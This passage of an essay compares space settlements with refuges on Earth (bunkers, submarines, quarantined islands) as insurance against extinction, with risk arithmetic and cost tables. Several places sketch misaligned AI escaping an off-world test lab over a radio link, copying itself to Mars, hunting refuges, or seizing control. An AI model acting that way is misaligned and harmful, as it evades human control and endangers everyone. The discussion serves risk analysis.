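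If an AI destroyed and outlived its makers, then spread through the galaxy, the silence would be harder to explain. Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to exploring space, so astronomers might expect to see signs of the machines instead. His theory works only if the AI almost always perishes too, perhaps in a nuclear war that it helped to start.

Garrett's hope for settlement also depends on distance protecting people from AI. He writes that if one planet fell to a misaligned AI, the others might survive and learn from its mistake. But a signal can carry an AI to Mars in minutes, so a species that settled a neighbouring planet before it built superintelligence could still lose both. Settling first would therefore help much less than he supposes.

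His claim about the order is more convincing than his claim about the galaxy. It doesn't depend on aliens, and the plans and forecasts of late 2026 support it for our own civilisation, the only one we can examine. It may not hold for every species. A species that evolved on a small planet with weak gravity, next to a planet with breathable air, might have settled that second planet before it had computers.

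### Whether AI could speed up settlement

Garrett also says that AI will probably be a key tool for settling other planets. Jim Cantrell, who was on SpaceX's founding team, said, "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up" (quoted in Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*).

Salotti's limit is the settlers' working time, and Musk's million people are there mainly to run factories. If robots did most of the work and could build more robots from Martian materials, a few hundred people might have the industry of a large country. Estimates based on human labour would then be much too high. But the settlers would depend on the same technology that many of them had left Earth to escape.

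AI cannot speed up every step toward independence. Suppose that independence would take 60 years without AI, 40 for engineering and 20 to see whether the first children grow up healthy. If AI made the engineering ten times faster, the total would still be 24 years. Progress on Mars would also be limited by launch windows, which open about every 26 months. Ten rounds of sending a machine, watching it fail and sending a better one would take nearly 22 years, unless robots already there could make the repairs. Engineers could learn from failures much faster on the Moon, which is only three days away.

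AI that could run an entire industrial economy without people would not depend on people on Earth either, and that independence is one of the conditions for a takeover. The danger from AI would therefore arrive before the settlement that AI made possible, too early for the settlement to protect people from it. If the AI proved safe, the settlement could still protect people against later disasters, such as an engineered plague.

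The delay also makes a settlement less useful against disease. In the earlier calculation with all AI risk shared, having a second world from the start lowered the chance of losing everything this century from 13.0 to 10.1 per cent. If the risk of a pandemic is spread evenly over the century and the second world becomes independent only after 50 years, the chance is 11.5 per cent, which is about half the reduction. If AI brought independence forward to the twentieth year, the chance would be 10.7 per cent.

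## The new dangers that settlement could create

The calculations so far leave out any dangers that settling a second world could create. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement would create so many dangers that people should not attempt it on a large scale, even when they can.

Deudney wants more space science, satellites that check whether countries are keeping their treaties, and protection against asteroids, as the planetary scientist Ian Crawford explains in *Brightening the Skies* (2022). But he objects to military expansion and to colonies, mining and large structures in space. Gottlieb finds six dangers of settlement in Deudney's argument. Settlement could lead to new wars, turn asteroids into weapons, weaken the restraints on dangerous technology, encourage tyranny, produce descendants who are alien to one another, and bring inventions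 with unforeseen dangers.

### Asteroids as weapons

In 1964 Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed steering an asteroid to serve as a "planetoid bomb", a plan Deudney describes in Open Forum's *Planet wars* (2022). A captured asteroid between 2 and 8 kilometres wide would strike with the energy of several million megatons of explosive and destroy whole countries. Cole and Cox thought it an ideal deterrent, partly because it would take hours to fall, so nobody would fear a surprise attack. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB means "small solar system body") says Carl Sagan later made the danger widely known.

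Deudney warned that the technologies for pushing an asteroid away from Earth are "essentially identical" to those for pushing one towards it. Shortly after he wrote this, in September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and cut the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. Deudney would forbid any single government or company to move asteroids. A consortium of leading states would do the work, using members of their own armed forces, and the states' suspicion of one another would keep the consortium from growing into a world government.

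The figures for natural impacts support his caution. Astronomers have traditionally put the chance of an impact large enough to cause extinction at about 1 in 100 million per year, or 1 in a million per century. The ability to move asteroids would do more harm than good if it created a greater chance than this of someone aiming one at Earth. Gottlieb replies that the benefit might outweigh the danger, since bases around the solar system could reach threatening asteroids sooner, but the natural risk these bases could remove is very small.

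Steering an asteroid into the Earth is much harder than deflecting one that is already going to hit. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move about 6,400 kilometres to miss. An attacker who starts with one that would pass a million kilometres away must move it more than 150 times as far, and with great precision. To do this within ten years with an asteroid 2 kilometres wide, the attacker would have to change the speed of some ten billion tonnes of rock by roughly 3 metres a second. Astronomers could see the asteroid coming, and defenders would need a much smaller push to make it miss. Nobody could carry out such an attack today, but a society that routinely moved asteroids for mining might be able to.

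### War between planets

Deudney expects some settlements to become rival states. A government of the whole Earth would then face foreign powers, and fear of them could turn it into a tyranny. He compares the inhabited solar system to the "Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", meaning small societies scattered over great distances and able to destroy one another. As Bleddyn Bowen puts it in a review of Deudney's book, the solar system would not escape mutually assured destruction.

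Rendall answers in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that distance makes war difficult and pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan have almost nothing to do with each other, so they do not fight, and barriers such as the Amazon may help to explain why South American countries have fought so few wars. If weapons took months to arrive, the target would also have time to prepare. However, one of Rendall's examples of a distance that once discouraged war is the Atlantic, which Spain crossed to conquer Mexico and Peru.

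Deudney also fears giant lasers that could strike across the inner solar system within minutes. A commenter on Rendall's essay cited an estimate that lasers have a range of about one light second, or 300,000 kilometres, against targets that can react. Mars never comes closer to Earth than about 55 million kilometres, far beyond that range. But the limit would give ships more protection than a domed town, which cannot dodge.

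The Space Review criticises Deudney for applying theories about neighbouring countries without adapting them to space. France and Germany always share a border, but the distance between Earth and Mars varies about sevenfold. An attack by ordinary spacecraft might be practical for only a few weeks every 26 months, which would make its timing easier to predict.

A war between planets need not end humanity. If Earth destroyed a settlement, humanity would lose its insurance against extinction but otherwise be where it was before. If settlers destroyed Earth, it would be the worst crime in history, but humanity would survive if the settlement were self-sufficient. Extinction would require each side to destroy the other. That is much more likely than two unrelated disasters destroying both, because people under attack usually retaliate.

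### Torres on conflict between the stars

The philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres, extended the argument to the whole galaxy in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018). Settlers would evolve or alter themselves into many species with different minds, religions and politics. They would live too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Without one, no civilisation could be sure what its neighbours intended, and each might be tempted to strike first. Torres borrowed this reasoning from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a ruler would live in a state of war. Torres predicted "perpetual anxiety" even between battles.

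The limited speed of light makes the problem of trust worse. If a civilisation starts building a weapon, neighbours 50 light years away learn of it 50 years later, and their protest takes another 50 years to arrive.

Ćirković (2019) gives several replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. One is that aggression comes from natural selection, so beings who no longer evolve that way should leave it behind. This is his weakest reply, because competition does not depend on genes. If some settlements seize resources faster than others, their way of life will spread.

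His argument about the practical difficulty of war is stronger. An invading fleet would arrive after a journey of many years to face an entire planetary system's industry, and the defenders could destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of other stars would have no owner, so plunder would make no sense. He also dismisses Torres's fear of weapons that destroy galaxies, calculating that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take all the energy in more than 3,000 Suns and tens of millions of years. But these arguments do not fully answer Torres, since a civilisation that strikes first out of fear wants safety rather than plunder.

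Ćirković also says that people will become more diverse on Earth too, where enemies can reach one another far more easily. He argues that if diversity must lead to war, governments would have to suppress it everywhere, and that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Gottlieb likewise expects people to alter their bodies whether or not they settle space. Both are right that humanity would change even if it stayed on Earth, though people on one planet can negotiate without waiting a century for a reply.

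Ćirković's most useful reply is that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Messages to Mars take minutes, while messages between galaxies take millions of years. He calls it naive to suggest that a Martian colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict any more than life on Earth will. Torres's argument may therefore be a good reason for caution about settling other stars, but it has little bearing on the settlements people might build in the next few centuries.

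### How far a government can reach

Kevin Kohler puts the limits for a working government at about three months for messages and six for armies. Messages to Mars arrive well within that limit, but a radio signal to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, takes 4.2 years, about 17 times the limit. Even a ship travelling at one and a half times the speed of light would take almost three years, far longer than the six months allowed for armies.

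Crawford thinks a federation could keep the peace throughout the solar system. A message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one might have taken weeks to travel from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787, when the American states drew up their constitution. Settlements would join the federation from the start and run their own local affairs. Crawford would also have the federation guarantee their residents' rights, because he accepts the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's warning that harsh conditions in space could favour tyranny. He acknowledges that the American federation did not prevent a civil war.

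But governments need to send people as well as messages. With present rockets, Mars is at the edge of Kohler's limit for armies, and Jupiter and everything beyond it are outside that limit. If officials on Earth learned of a secret laboratory on Mars just after a launch window closed, they would have to wait about 26 months for the next one, and their inspectors would then travel for at least six more. The laboratory's staff would have more than two and a half years to finish their work or hide it. Inspectors who lived on Mars could act sooner, but they would depend on the settlers for air.

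### Forbidden work on other worlds

Each independent world would give people another place to do work that Earth had banned. If governments on Earth outlawed mirror bacteria or superintelligence, researchers who disliked the ban could move to one of these worlds. Governments might also relax their own rules for fear that settlers would get ahead, much as they now fear that rival countries will.

Deudney's example is artificial superintelligence. Gottlieb finds this a curious choice, since settlers would know that distance could not protect them from it and so would have no reason to be less careful. But companies on Earth know that a disaster would harm them too, and they race anyway. Gottlieb has a better answer when he says that he expects superintelligence to come no later than settlement, because restraints in space would then come too late to matter.

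That reply does not work for engineered organisms. Mirror bacteria in a Martian laboratory could hurt people on Earth if somebody carried them there, although settlers might reasonably think Earth was safe from them.

Isolation could also make research safer. Garrett suggests using other planets and outposts as test sites where people could study advanced AI without immediately endangering everyone. Gottlieb makes a similar point about nanotechnology. Isolation would work poorly for AI, because researchers would need a radio link to get their results, and an AI could use it to send itself to Earth. A company racing to develop AI would also be unlikely to wait for a laboratory on Mars. Simple replicators are better suited to off-world testing, since they could not cross space by themselves. But the safest place to test them would be an uninhabited, remotely operated station, which would not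 require a settlement.

### More worlds, more chances of a shared disaster

Suppose each settlement has a chance p per century of releasing something that destroys every world, by accident or on purpose. As with Bostrom's attackers, the chance that at least one of n independent settlements does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, the risk per century is 1 per cent for ten settlements, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000.

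More worlds also protect people better against local disasters, so there may be a best number of worlds to settle. Toby Ord worked out an example in the discussion under JordanStone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). In it, each world has a 10 per cent chance per century of a disaster that destroys only that world, and survivors elsewhere can resettle it. Ord set p at one in a million. The table adds a column for a higher value of p.

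| Number of worlds | Risk of losing all, p = 1 in 1,000 | Risk of losing all, p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 0.60% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

In Ord's example, the risk is lowest with about six worlds, or with three if p is 1 in 1,000. Ord chose his numbers arbitrarily and called the model overly simple, but it shows how expansion could first reduce the danger and then increase it. One way he suggested to avoid the increase is for most settlements to lack the means to cause a shared disaster, for instance because their inhabitants chose simpler technology.

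A similar calculation applies to the first settlement. Let q be the chance of a local catastrophe on each world, and m the chance that the new world releases a shared one. If the new world is as robust as Earth, it lowers the total risk only when

(1 − m)(1 − q²) > 1 − q, or m < q/(1 + q).

Earth's own chance of releasing a shared catastrophe cancels out. If engineered pandemics are the only local risk, q is 1/30 on Ord's estimate, so m must be below about 3.2 per cent for the settlement to do more good than harm. That limit falls to about 1 per cent if the settlement has only a 30 per cent chance of outliving Earth after a local catastrophe. Ord put the risk from misaligned AI on Earth at 10 per cent this century, so even a robust Martian civilisation would do more harm than good if it were a third as likely as Earth to build such an AI.

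An early settlement that imported its computer chips could hardly train a superintelligence by itself, so m would be tiny. But it also could not survive long without Earth. The industry that would make settlers self-sufficient would also let them build dangerous things without Earth's help.

JordanStone worries about disasters that might spread between stars and threaten the galaxy, including hostile self-replicating probes, superintelligence and vacuum collapse. The essay argues that one becomes almost certain given enough worlds and time. Several of these disasters may be physically impossible. Lukas Finnveden, a critic in the discussion, also expects defence to be easier than attack, partly because a distant target could make weapons miss by moving unpredictably. His point applies to probes and lasers, but no defence would stop a vacuum collapse if somebody could cause one.

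Other critics expect people to send AI monitors with the settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a system in which every interstellar ship carries a superintelligent enforcer. The enforcer would stop settlers from building weapons that threaten everyone, seizing other people's territory or causing suffering on a vast scale, and would otherwise leave them alone. Forethought admits that a fault shared by every enforcer would endanger all the settlements at once. The plan would therefore replace one shared risk with another, and would be worthwhile only if people had learned to build trustworthy superintelligence.

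### Technologies that settlers would need

Settlement could also speed up the development of the technologies that some people hope to escape. Settlers might want AI to run their habitats and factories, engineered microbes to make plastics and medicines from Martian air and ice, and crops altered to grow in dim light. Because supplies from Earth would be expensive, they would also have an unusually strong reason to want factories that copied themselves.

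*Dark Skies Book Review* argues that many of the technologies Deudney opposes are only loosely connected to space. The objection is fair for AI, since demand from businesses and governments on Earth is already enormous and a few settlers would add almost nothing to it. It is also fair for genetic engineering, where most of the demand comes from medicine and farming. It is weaker for self-copying factories, because companies on Earth can buy parts from one another and so have less need than settlers for a factory that makes everything.

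Drexler's proposed safeguard, making the machines depend on an ingredient that is rare in nature, would be awkward for such factories. If the ingredient came from Earth, the settlement would not be self-sufficient. If the settlers made it themselves, they would have to guard the supply and keep their machines from gaining the ability to produce it.

### Whether expansion would spread suffering

A larger population is likely to contain more suffering, even if most people live well. The researcher Marko Kovic imagines two billion people on Venus with chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to improve its atmosphere, and 500,000 on Mars with diseased bones and muscles. Others fear that settlers would fill new planets with wild animals that starve or eat one another, or would run computer simulations of minds in agony. *Far Coordination* suggests that governments might be able to police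 such simulations on several planets, but not around different stars.

Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, objects that these arguments depend on negative utilitarianism, a minority view on which reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is all that matters. He overstates this, because people who give happiness and suffering equal weight should also oppose settlement if they expect it to produce more suffering than happiness. Gottlieb suggests that readers test their own views by imagining a world in which 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in bliss, and asking how many blissful people would make that world worth creating. Someone who answers "a few hundred" can accept far more risk of suffering in space than someone who says no number is enough. Gottlieb adds that if the sick settlers in Kovic's example still had lives worth living, their existence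 would be a gain according to most moral theories.

### Rules for settlers

Kovic thought it mattered little in practice whether settlement would be good overall, because governments and companies were already working towards it and a worldwide ban was unrealistic. Rather than call for a ban, he wanted researchers to concentrate on how to govern settlement.

A ban on settling other worlds would be easier to enforce than a ban on AI research, because sending thousands of people to Mars would require huge rockets and launch sites that satellites can see. But few governments are likely to want a ban while a dangerous settlement is still decades away. They could build on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit or on other worlds and makes governments responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space. The treaty makes no provision for a settlement that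 declares independence.

Earth will have the most influence over settlers while they still need its supplies. Governments could supply them on the condition that they accept resident inspectors, keep their laboratories open and give advance notice before moving an asteroid. JordanStone recalls Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, after which Earth could no longer control what the settlers did. Rules that the settlers thought unfair would give them a reason to become self-sustaining sooner, as British taxes helped to drive the American colonies to independence.

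## Refuges on Earth as an alternative

A settlement that could survive without Earth is probably decades away, and it might create dangers of its own. A refuge on Earth, prepared so that some people survive a global catastrophe and can rebuild, could provide some of the same protection sooner. After most disasters, its residents would still have normal gravity, breathable air and plenty of abandoned tools.

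Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set a high standard of "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. They also want refuges to be secret, so that desperate outsiders don't break in, and permanently occupied, because a catastrophe might come without warning.

### Shelters underground and in ice

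Jebari (2015), in *Existential risks: exploring a robust risk reduction strategy*, borrows the idea of a safety barrier from engineering. A ship with watertight compartments can stay afloat whatever made the hole. Jebari hopes that self-sufficient underground refuges, with people always inside, would similarly protect humanity, even from a disaster nobody had foreseen.

Getting rid of heat from an underground refuge may be harder than digging it. A person's food supplies energy at a rate of about 100 watts. If crops under lamps turn 1 per cent of the electricity into food, each resident needs 10 kilowatts of lighting, nearly all of which ends up as heat. A refuge for 100 people would then have to get rid of a megawatt of heat. Baum and colleagues suggest piping it into groundwater or the surrounding rock, or building the refuge in ice. A megawatt would melt some 260 tonnes of ice a day, so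 even a polar refuge would need careful planning. Residents could avoid most of the heat by living on stored food, which takes up space, or by making food chemically, which uses less energy, though the food may be unpleasant to eat.

Few people would agree to spend their lives in a shelter, so crews would probably take turns, and each new crew could bring in a disease. Suppose several shelters each change crews once a year, on evenly spaced dates, and lock their doors when somebody discovers a new pathogen. If the pathogen has already spread unnoticed for H months, the share of shelters whose crews went in before it appeared is 1 − H/12, which is three-quarters after three months, half after six and none after a year or more. Longer shifts would help, as would a quarantine before each crew went in.

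### Submarines and undersea bases

In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green prefer nuclear submarines as refuges, which already make their own oxygen and fresh water and are very hard to find. The sea also cools them. A deep bunker would be much harder to cool, because rock gets about 25°C hotter with every kilometre of depth.

Turchin and Green's main candidate for a refuge is the American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each. Without the missiles, it could hold 1,416 tonnes of supplies, enough to last the crew five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. They think a submarine could also go about five years without an overhaul in port, but they say the longest known stay under water is about three months.

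Converting an old submarine into a refuge might cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and building a new one about $2 billion. The cheapest option, at most $100 million, is to leave military submarines on duty but stock them with seeds, tools and practical books and add more women to their crews. The novelist David Brin suggested pairing a submarine with a larger base moored under water. The submarine would supply power and transport, and the base would have room for more people, stores and farming equipment.

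A submarine crew would eventually have to come ashore and start farming, and would use frozen sperm and eggs to add genetic variety. Turchin and Green put the chance that submarines would ensure human survival at only 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the catastrophe. They call refuges a "Plan B" and would rather prevent the catastrophe.

### Islands that close their borders

An island country can become a refuge without building anything new, but it has to stop people from arriving, or quarantine them, before the disease gets in. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* concludes that strict quarantine of ships seems to have delayed or kept out influenza in at least four places. American Samoa was one of those with a lower death rate.

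*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. It used nine groups of measures covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. A later ranking used 14 factors, including education, military strength, health security and vulnerability to climate change. It put the same three countries at the top, followed by Japan and Cuba, according to Newswise.

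Covid was a mild real-world test of these ideas. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. But a high ranking did not guarantee a low death rate. Trinidad and Tobago was in the later ranking's top ten, yet by January 2022 it had officially recorded 228 Covid deaths per 100,000 people, nearly as many as the United States.

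A refuge doesn't have to be an island. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) cites China, which has the world's longest land border, and the state of Western Australia. Western Australia had recorded 0.34 Covid deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 255 in the United States by the same date, and had kept exporting iron ore. Baum and Adams call a place like this an "open" refuge because it continues to trade, while a "closed" refuge has no contact with outsiders.

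The more infectious Omicron variant then showed the limits of an open refuge. Western Australia ended its border policy in March 2022, when most of its people had been vaccinated and keeping the virus out had become very costly. China kept its restrictions, and a strict lockdown in Shanghai caused food shortages. People would tolerate more hardship to avoid a disease that killed most of its victims, but a single infected sailor could still bring it into the refuge.

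Closing borders completely would be expensive. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* cites an estimate that stopping 95 per cent of American imports and exports for a year would halve the country's economic output. Jehn and colleagues warn that even Australia and New Zealand would struggle without foreign medicine, fuel and fertiliser. They find that Australia is the most resilient country overall, but that no place is safe from every kind of catastrophe. They also acknowledge that a small group of researchers has produced much of the work on these two countries. Boyd co-wrote their review, so its support for his rankings is not fully independent.

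Australia has more than 25 million people, with farms, mines, universities and hospitals. Musk hopes to have a million people on Mars. If a disease spared Australia, its people would struggle without imports, but they would start with far more industry than any space settlement is likely to have this century.

### Whether refuges add anything

The best-known sceptic is the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover when survivors outside could not.

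He thinks most catastrophes would fail one of the last two conditions. A hostile AI or runaway replicators would kill the people in the refuge too. Most other disasters would leave many people alive outside. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, submarines are always at sea, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from everyone else. Even if only one person in 10,000 survived, about 800,000 people would remain, with most of the world's houses, farms and grain stores still standing.

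Beckstead thinks refuges could help more after a famine or the collapse of society. They would hold a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but their residents would be organised and have everything in one place, while other survivors might be scattered or fighting. The economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since 100 people couldn't run an industrial economy. Beckstead replied that many such people would survive anyway. He expected more benefit from ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, stores of useful goods, and research into producing food quickly in an emergency.

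Turchin and Green think Beckstead underestimates engineered disease. They describe an attacker who releases many different pathogens at once. Beckstead had already allowed an exception for a pathogen that reached isolated peoples through animals or the environment. Mirror-image bacteria, which scientists warned about some ten years later, fit that exception closely and weaken his argument a good deal.

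Gottlieb cites Beckstead's doubts as a reason to prefer Mars, but they also apply to a Martian settlement. If a disease spared people on remote islands, humanity would survive without either a settlement or a bunker.

### What refuges and settlements would cost

In 2019 the blog Slate Star Codex held a contest for "adversarial collaborations", in which two people who disagree investigate a question and write up their conclusions together. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, began on opposite sides, one favouring settlements in space and the other sealed communities on Earth.

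They estimated that a refuge for 4,000 families would cost about $250,000 per family to build, or $1 billion in all. For Mars, they started with Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million people. Scaled down to the same 4,000 families, or 16,000 people, that came to between $1.6 billion and $160 billion for transport alone. They concluded that refuges gave nearly as much protection for much less money.

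The cost estimate for the refuge is far too low. It is the price of the world's largest office building, which has about 600,000 square metres of floor. The farms that Cannon and Britt designed for Mars need 52 square metres per person, so farms for 16,000 people would need more space than the whole building has, even without housing. The estimate also leaves out the power supply and the cost of an airtight structure. Biosphere 2 cost roughly $150 million for eight people, or nearly $19 million each. At that rate, the refuge would cost $300 billion. A larger and plainer building should be much cheaper per person, but $250,000 per family is not a realistic price for a refuge that makes its own food and air.

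The lower Mars figure, which amounts to $100,000 per settler, is no more realistic. Internetua gave a launch cost of at least $900,000 per tonne, and SpaceX's 2024 list price for its Falcon 9 rocket, about $70 million for some 17 tonnes, is more than four times as much per tonne. Suppose each settler needs one tonne landed on Mars, and landing each tonne requires five tonnes in Earth orbit, mostly fuel. Transport for 16,000 people would then cost between $72 billion and $330 billion. One tonne per settler is also very little, since the International Space Station has about 60 tonnes for each of its seven crew. If Starship ever reached SpaceX's target of $10 per kilogram, the same calculation would give $800 million, which is below the bottom of the range.

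| Project | People | Estimated cost | Cost per person | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed refuge (Nick D and Rob S) | 16,000 | $1 billion | $62,500 | Farms, power and airtight construction |
| Converted submarine (Turchin and Green) | 155 | $0.1–1 billion | $0.6–6.5 million | Crew pay and major repairs |
| New submarine refuge (Turchin and Green) | 200–500 | $2 billion | $4–10 million | Crew pay and major repairs |
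| Mars, scaled from Musk's estimate | 16,000 | $1.6–160 billion | $0.1–10 million | Everything except transport |
| Mars, at recent launch prices | 16,000 | $72–330 billion | $4.5–21 million | Everything except transport |

The figures are too rough to say exactly how much cheaper a refuge would be. The better reason for starting on Earth is that mistakes would be less deadly, because people could open the door if the air supply failed. Nick D and Rob S also point out that a Mars settlement would rely on the same kind of closed system, so engineers would have to make one work on Earth anyway. The advocate of space settlement agreed for these reasons that refuges should come first.

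Meanwhile, the advocate of refuges had also changed sides. A government that tired of paying for a refuge could close it, whereas bringing thousands of settlers home from Mars would take billions of dollars and several years of votes. The advocate thought this settled the debate and conceded "without reservation".

That concession went too far, because a government could abandon settlers who still needed supplies by cancelling the supply ships, which would be worse than closing a building in Arizona. Mars has the advantage only once the settlement can support itself. Governments can also keep a remote base going for a long time if it has another use. The United States has kept people at the South Pole year-round since the 1950s, mainly for science.

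Spreading refuges among several owners would also help. If a refuge has a 3 per cent chance of closing each year, the chance that it is still open after 50 years is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 per cent. With ten refuges in different countries, the chance that at least one is open rises to about 91 per cent, if the decisions to close them are independent. Nick D and Rob S proposed something like this, with the United Nations helping smaller countries to build their own. But governments might all lose interest during the same quiet decades, so the true figure would be lower.

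### Protection from disease, AI and replicators

Refuges are most useful against engineered disease, though they lack the automatic quarantine of a voyage to Mars. Nick D and Rob S imagined a lively technology centre that would lock its doors only in times of trouble. In a comment on the collaboration, John Schilling doubted that a community would work if its members could come and go freely until then. A disease could easily get in before anyone noticed it was spreading.

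But refuges could be ready much sooner than a settlement. Under the earlier assumptions, a second world that became independent after 50 years would remove about a third of the century's extinction risk from engineered disease. Refuges that opened in five years would reduce that risk as much if they had roughly a one-in-three chance of saving humanity from such a disease. Turchin and Green's figure for submarines is well below that, so refuges would probably need to include islands and sealed shelters too.

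Mirror-image bacteria would require better shelters. Fans can push filtered air into a building to keep the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so that air leaks out through cracks instead of in. A good filter lets through about 3 in 10,000 of the particles that are hardest to catch. Suppose the air outside contained ten mirror bacteria per cubic metre. A person breathes about 5,500 cubic metres a year, so with one filter each resident would inhale about 16 bacteria a year. With two filters in a row, each would inhale about one every 200 years. Nobody knows how many mirror bacteria it would take to cause an infection.

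Contaminated soil might be harder to deal with than contaminated air. If the bacteria stayed in the soil, five years of stored food would only postpone the residents' deaths. To survive, they would have to grow food indoors and wear protective suits outside for generations. Settlers on Mars would live in much the same way, but people on Earth could filter their air instead of making it and disinfect spare parts from the nearest town.

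Refuges offer very little protection from a misaligned AI trying to kill everyone. The AI could find a refuge through building contracts, satellite photographs or the heat it gives off. Nick D and Rob S counted this risk of discovery as an advantage for settling space, but a signal or a spacecraft could carry the AI to Mars too. Turchin and Green describe a more limited case, in which a computer virus with some AI abilities turns robots and military drones against people. The attack would end when the robots ran out of power and spare parts, and a submarine in a remote part of the ocean might outlast it. A refuge would need to stay off the internet to keep the virus out.

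Settlement's advantage over refuges is clearest against self-replicating machines. Machines that ate living matter could consume the people and crops in a shelter, and even the simple rubber-eating kind that worried Freitas could destroy its seals. If the machines had consumed everything outside, the survivors would come out to a world where nothing grew. People on Mars would probably be safe. But nobody can yet build such machines, whereas the tools for engineering a pathogen already exist.

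## How to divide money and effort among the strategies

People who want to reduce the risk of extinction could pay for safer laboratories, vaccine factories, bunkers or rockets. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) compares such projects by sorting them according to the stage at which they would stop a catastrophe.

### Three layers of defence

After prevention come two more layers. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, for example by isolating the first city with a new disease. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, which is the purpose of refuges and settlements. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is

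p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 20 per cent chance of escaping this century, an escape has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then 20% × 50% × 10%, or 1 per cent. Halving any of the three factors lowers it to 0.5 per cent, so the money should go first to whichever is cheapest to halve. A cut of a given number of percentage points helps more when the factor is smaller. Taking five points off the chance of an escape lowers the risk of extinction to 0.75 per cent, while taking five points off the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone lowers it to 0.5 per cent.

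A probability close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe if it struck, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and none on trying to contain the damage.

With a misaligned AI that could reach every settlement, the last factor is the one near 100 per cent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such an AI tries to seize control, a 50 per cent chance that people fail to stop it, and a 98 per cent chance that it then kills everyone. The risk of extinction is 9.8 per cent. A settlement that lowered the last factor to 93 per cent would reduce this risk only to 9.3 per cent, while halving the chance that the AI tries to seize control would reduce it to 4.9 per cent.

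The settlement's gain of half a percentage point is still worth having. It equals the gain from halving the last factor in the pandemic example, because both catastrophes have a 10 per cent chance of becoming global and both measures cut the last factor by five points. But hiding from an intelligent pursuer is much harder than hiding from a virus, so the settlement's five-point cut would probably cost far more.

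Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should cover all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in each one soon run out. Suppose halving the risk for the first time costs $1 billion through prevention, $2 billion through response or $4 billion through refuges, and each further halving through the same layer costs twice as much as the last. A donor with $5 billion should buy two halvings through prevention and one through response, and spend nothing on refuges. A donor with $17 billion should buy three halvings through prevention, two through response and one through refuges, which would cut a 1 per cent risk to about 0.016 per cent. Spending the $17 billion on prevention alone would buy only four halvings and leave the risk at about 0.06 per cent.

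The model does not cover how to divide money between different dangers, such as AI and disease. It also leaves out the effects of one layer on another. For instance, travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but also slow the search for a treatment.

One event can also weaken every layer. In 1977 a bomb at one airport in the Canary Islands diverted planes to another, where two collided on the crowded runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. If a war raised each factor in the pandemic example by half, the risk of extinction would rise from 1 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Preventing wars may therefore be a good way to prevent extinction, even if no war could kill everyone by itself.

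### Choosing projects under a fixed budget

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, treat the choice as a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. The bag is the budget and the items are projects. They score each project by how much it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe per dollar. A $2 billion project that lowers the chance by 0.4 percentage points scores 0.2 points per billion dollars, twice as much as a $10 billion project that lowers it by one point.

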